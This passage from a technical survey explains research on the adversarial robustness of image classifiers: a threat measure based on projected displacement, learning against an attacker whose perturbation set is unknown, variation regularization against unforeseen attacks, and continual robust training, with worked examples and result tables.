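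The earlier drawing of a dot and a vertical line gives a two-dimensional example. One class begins a centimeter to the right of the dot. Suppose another class begins ten centimeters to the left of it.

| Move | Length | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 cm | 0.8 |
| Up | 0.8 cm | 0.4 |
| Left | 0.8 cm | 0.08 |
| Left | 8 cm | 0.8 |
| Up | 3 cm | 1.5 |

The first three moves have the same length but very different threats. The rightward move covers 80% of the distance to the line, and the leftward one covers 8% of the distance to the class on that side. Moving straight up never changes the label, but moving diagonally up and to the right changes it after 1.41 centimeters. An upward move of 0.8 centimeters covers 0.57 centimeters in that diagonal direction, which is 40% of the way and the largest fraction for any unsafe direction.

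With a threshold of 1, the set includes the eight-centimeter move to the left and nothing beyond the line. No circle around the dot can do both. Muthukumar and colleagues prove in general that no change with a threat of 1 or less alters the true label, so robustness on the exact set never conflicts with correctness. The set can still be too small, as it is here, where it excludes the three-centimeter move up even though that move stays within the dot's class.

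### Approximating unsafe directions with training images

Computing the exact threat requires the true label of every possible image, so the practical version uses training images. The label must change somewhere between x and any training image of another class, so the direction toward that image is unsafe. Muthukumar and colleagues replace the unknown distance g\* in that direction with half the distance to the image. If they used the full distance, a change that went 90% of the way to the image would have a threat of only 0.9 in that direction.

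For ImageNet, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* uses 50 images per class, spread out to represent the class, which gives almost 50,000 unsafe directions for each input. According to the preprint, at least 20 per class were needed to give the differences between training images of different classes a threat above 1, and 50 was the most the available computers could handle. Each direction restricts δ to one side of a flat surface, so the set of allowed changes is convex. An attack can bring any change inside the set by shrinking it, for example by dividing a change with a threat of 1.6 by 1.6.

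This set is closely related to one from an earlier section. For a training image z of another class, a threat of at most 1 means

$$\Big\langle\delta,\frac{z-x}{\|z-x\|_2}\Big\rangle\le\tfrac12\|z-x\|_2$$

which holds exactly when x + δ is at least as close to x as to z in l_2 distance. The set is therefore Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's region around x, computed from 50 images per class instead of all the data.

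It has the same weakness. In the 100-pixel image, the label depends on a stroke of four white pixels. If the other 96 pixels differ by 0.3 from one image to the next, the squared distance to an image without the stroke is 4 + 96 × 0.09 = 12.64. Erasing the stroke then has a threat of 4 / (12.64 / 2) ≈ 0.63, so the set includes a change that alters the label. The theorem about true labels applies only to the exact threat.

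### Tests against DreamSim and on robust classifiers

Muthukumar and colleagues compared their measure with DreamSim, an existing perceptual distance fine-tuned on human judgments of similarity. They applied 30 kinds of corruption at five severities to 5,000 ImageNet images and treated the corruptions as changes that preserve the label. For changes that alter the label, they used the differences between pairs of photographs from different classes.

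The l_infinity norm could not separate the two groups, because many corruptions were as large as a switch to another photograph. Projected displacement and DreamSim both had thresholds that excluded the label-changing differences and kept most of the corruptions. They disagreed mainly about some blur and noise, to which projected displacement gave low values and DreamSim high ones. People could still recognize the objects in these images, so here the simpler measure was closer to the true label. For one photograph of a rose hip, four changes with the same l_infinity norm of 240/255 had these threats:

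| Change | Threat | True label |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger or weaker colors | 0.38 | same |
| Random noise | 0.82 | same |
| Motion blur | 1.30 | same |
| Change toward another class | 3.16 | different |

A threshold of 1 would wrongly exclude the motion blur. The larger comparison replaces the entire photograph, which is about as large a change as possible, so it is an easy test of whether a measure can exclude label-changing images. It does not test how either measure would treat a small edit that swaps one object for another, like the tennis ball and the strawberry.

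A measure based on whole images also counts changes to the background. One variant counts only the pixels that another network assigns to the main object. In one example, this lowered the threat of a corrupted background from 1.4 to 0 and raised that of a corrupted object from 0.68 to 1.78. The measure then depends on a network again, and an attacker might try to mislead that network.

Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench on changes whose l_infinity norm and projected displacement were both at most 16/255.

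| Classifier | l_infinity limit only | Both limits |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

They read the higher accuracies as a sign that the second limit removes unsafe changes, but accuracy cannot fall when a set shrinks, whichever changes are removed. The second limit must have removed many changes that preserve the label, because a displacement of 16/255 is only 0.06, far below the threshold of 1 at which the exact set is already safe.

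The accuracies in the right-hand column are probably too high as well, because AutoAttack searched only under the l_infinity limit and the researchers then moved its results into the smaller set. When Shirian and colleagues trimmed l_1 attacks in a similar way, the attacks succeeded about half as often as those that searched under the right limit. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that adapted attacks would often give lower accuracies and invite others to develop them.

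### Learning from an attacker when the set is unknown

A defender may have no description of the perturbation set, only an attacker to train against. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) proves what a two-class learner can achieve in this case. The most capable attacker it considers receives a classifier and a labeled input, and either returns a change in the hidden set that causes an error or guarantees that none exists.

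The simplest algorithm presents each training input to this attacker. Whenever an attack succeeds, the learner adds the attacked input to its data with the original label and updates the classifier. It stops after a full pass without a successful attack. If at least one available classifier withstands every change in the hidden set, the number of updates is at most the Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner that corrects itself after each one.

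Suppose the available classifiers are 1,024 cut-offs on a scale, each labelling inputs "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The learner predicts the label that most of the remaining cut-offs assign. Each mistake then rules out at least half of them, so after ten mistakes only one is left. No attacker can succeed more than ten times, whatever its perturbation set. Montasser and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of successful attacks. In this example, some hidden perturbation sets allow about five against any learner, even one that knows the exact distribution of unperturbed inputs.

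With infinitely many cut-offs, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, and no algorithm can guarantee robustness with a limited number of queries to the attacker. A learner that knows the perturbation set can still succeed, because the amount of data it needs depends on the VC dimension, a different measure of complexity that stays small for cut-offs. Knowing the set therefore helps even a learner that has access to a perfect attacker.

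A perfect attacker is usually impractical because deciding whether a damaging change exists takes too long for large networks. If the attacker sometimes misses, the learner can keep each classifier until an attack succeeds and release one that has withstood enough attacks in a row. A classifier that fails on 1% of attacked inputs has less than a 1% chance of withstanding 500 in a row. But this guarantee covers only the attacker used in training, and a better one may succeed much more often.

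If the learner can keep updating after release, the limit of ten in the example holds against any attacker, including one that changes its methods. But each successful attack is then a real failure of the system, and somebody must notice it and supply the true label. Montasser and colleagues say that their methods may not yet be easy to implement. Projected gradient descent on a deep network follows the same general plan, but the proofs do not cover it.

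### Limiting how much any attack can change

A defender can also prepare for attacks that nobody has yet tried. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, consider a network trained on a set S and attacked with a larger set T that contains S. Let h be the network's internal values at some layer, or its final scores. The variation of h over a set N is

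$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a,b\,\in\,N(x)}\|h(a)-h(b)\|_2\Big]$$

which is the largest difference between the values for two allowed versions of the same input, averaged over inputs. Their bound on the extra loss from the larger set is

$$L_T-L_S\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

where σ limits how fast the scores can change with h, and ρ how fast the loss can change with the scores. The worst change in S also lies in T, so h cannot differ between it and the worst change in T by more than the variation.

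The defender does not know T and can reduce only the variation on S. Doing so helps if a small variation on S implies a small variation on T. Dai and colleagues prove such a relation for l_p balls and linear features that do not stretch some directions far more than others. The relation fails if S contains only the unperturbed input, because the variation on S is then zero however unstable the network is elsewhere. For deep networks they have only measurements. Across 315 saved versions of a CIFAR-10 network per training norm, variation on larger l_p sets grew at most roughly in proportion to variation on S.

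Variation regularization adds V(h,S), multiplied by a chosen weight, to the adversarial training loss. The table shows its effect on ResNet-18 networks. Union accuracy here covers the training attack, l_infinity at 12/255, l_2 at 1, bending and recoloring. ImageNette consists of ten ImageNet classes.

| Dataset and training ball | Unperturbed, without penalty | Unperturbed, with penalty | Union accuracy, without | Union accuracy, with |
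|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_2 at 0.5 | 88.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity at 8/255 | 82.8% | 72.9% | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-100, l_infinity at 8/255 | 54.9% | 49.0% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| ImageNette, l_infinity at 8/255 | 80.6% | 78.0% | 25.7% | 31.8% |

The largest gain was against bending, where the l_2 network's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 34.4%. The penalty also improved perceptual training with the AlexNet distance on CIFAR-10, raising accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8% without reducing accuracy on unperturbed images. But union accuracy over the l_infinity, l_2, bending and recoloring attacks rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%.

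A small variation keeps the two losses close but does not make either small. A network that gives the same scores to every image has no variation, yet it cannot distinguish between classes. This helps explain why the penalty usually lowered accuracy on unperturbed images. Dai and colleagues also warn that their bound can be loose and may predict the loss under a new attack poorly.

### Updating a network as attacks appear

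Even with such a penalty, new attacks will break some released networks, and retraining from scratch each time would leave them exposed for longer. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, train a network on the attacks known at release and fine-tune it when a new one appears. Their goal, which they call continual adaptive robustness, is to keep the loss over the union of all known attacks within a looser limit for a fixed period after each new attack is discovered, and within a stricter limit the rest of the time.

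Fine-tuning against a new attack can undo robustness to old ones, much as fine-tuning for several norms lowered l_infinity accuracy earlier. The 2025 paper bounds the difference between the losses under any two attacks, even when neither set contains the other. With probability at least 1 − ρ over a sample of n inputs,

$$L_1-L_2\le\frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(D_1(x_i)+D_2(x_i)\big)+M_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

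D₁(x) and D₂(x) are the largest l_2 distances by which the two attacks can move the network's final scores for input x, M₁ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, and M₂ is the largest possible loss. With 10,000 inputs, a largest loss of 1 and 95% probability, the last term is only 0.014, so the bound depends almost entirely on how far the attacks move the scores.

The theorem is more useful as a reason to limit that movement than as a guarantee for a real network, because it requires a loss that has a maximum and changes smoothly with the scores. The usual training loss generally has no maximum, and the classification error jumps when a tiny change in the scores changes the answer.

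The resulting penalty is the largest distance between the scores for the original and an attacked version. Variation regularization compares two attacked versions instead. To save time, the researchers search for the largest distance in a single step. They use the penalty in the initial 100 rounds of training and in the ten rounds of fine-tuning after each new attack.

The experiments covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, and introduced four attacks one after another in two orders. The penalty raised union accuracy over l_2, bending and recoloring attacks by 5.48 percentage points compared with the same procedure without it. In separate tests of fine-tuning, the gain was up to 7.85 points. A penalty that takes less compute, based on random noise instead of an attack, improved robustness to new attacks after the initial training, but preserving robustness during fine-tuning required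 the attack-based penalty.

Dai and colleagues assume that the defender learns of each new attack and can reproduce it for training. If attackers keep an attack secret, it never enters the union, so the measured loss can stay within the limit while the network fails in use. The strict limit also stays the same as the list of attacks grows, and some lists make it impossible to meet. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, if the l_infinity attack came first and the l_1 attack later, the network would have a robust error of at least 50% on their union after any amount of fine-tuning.
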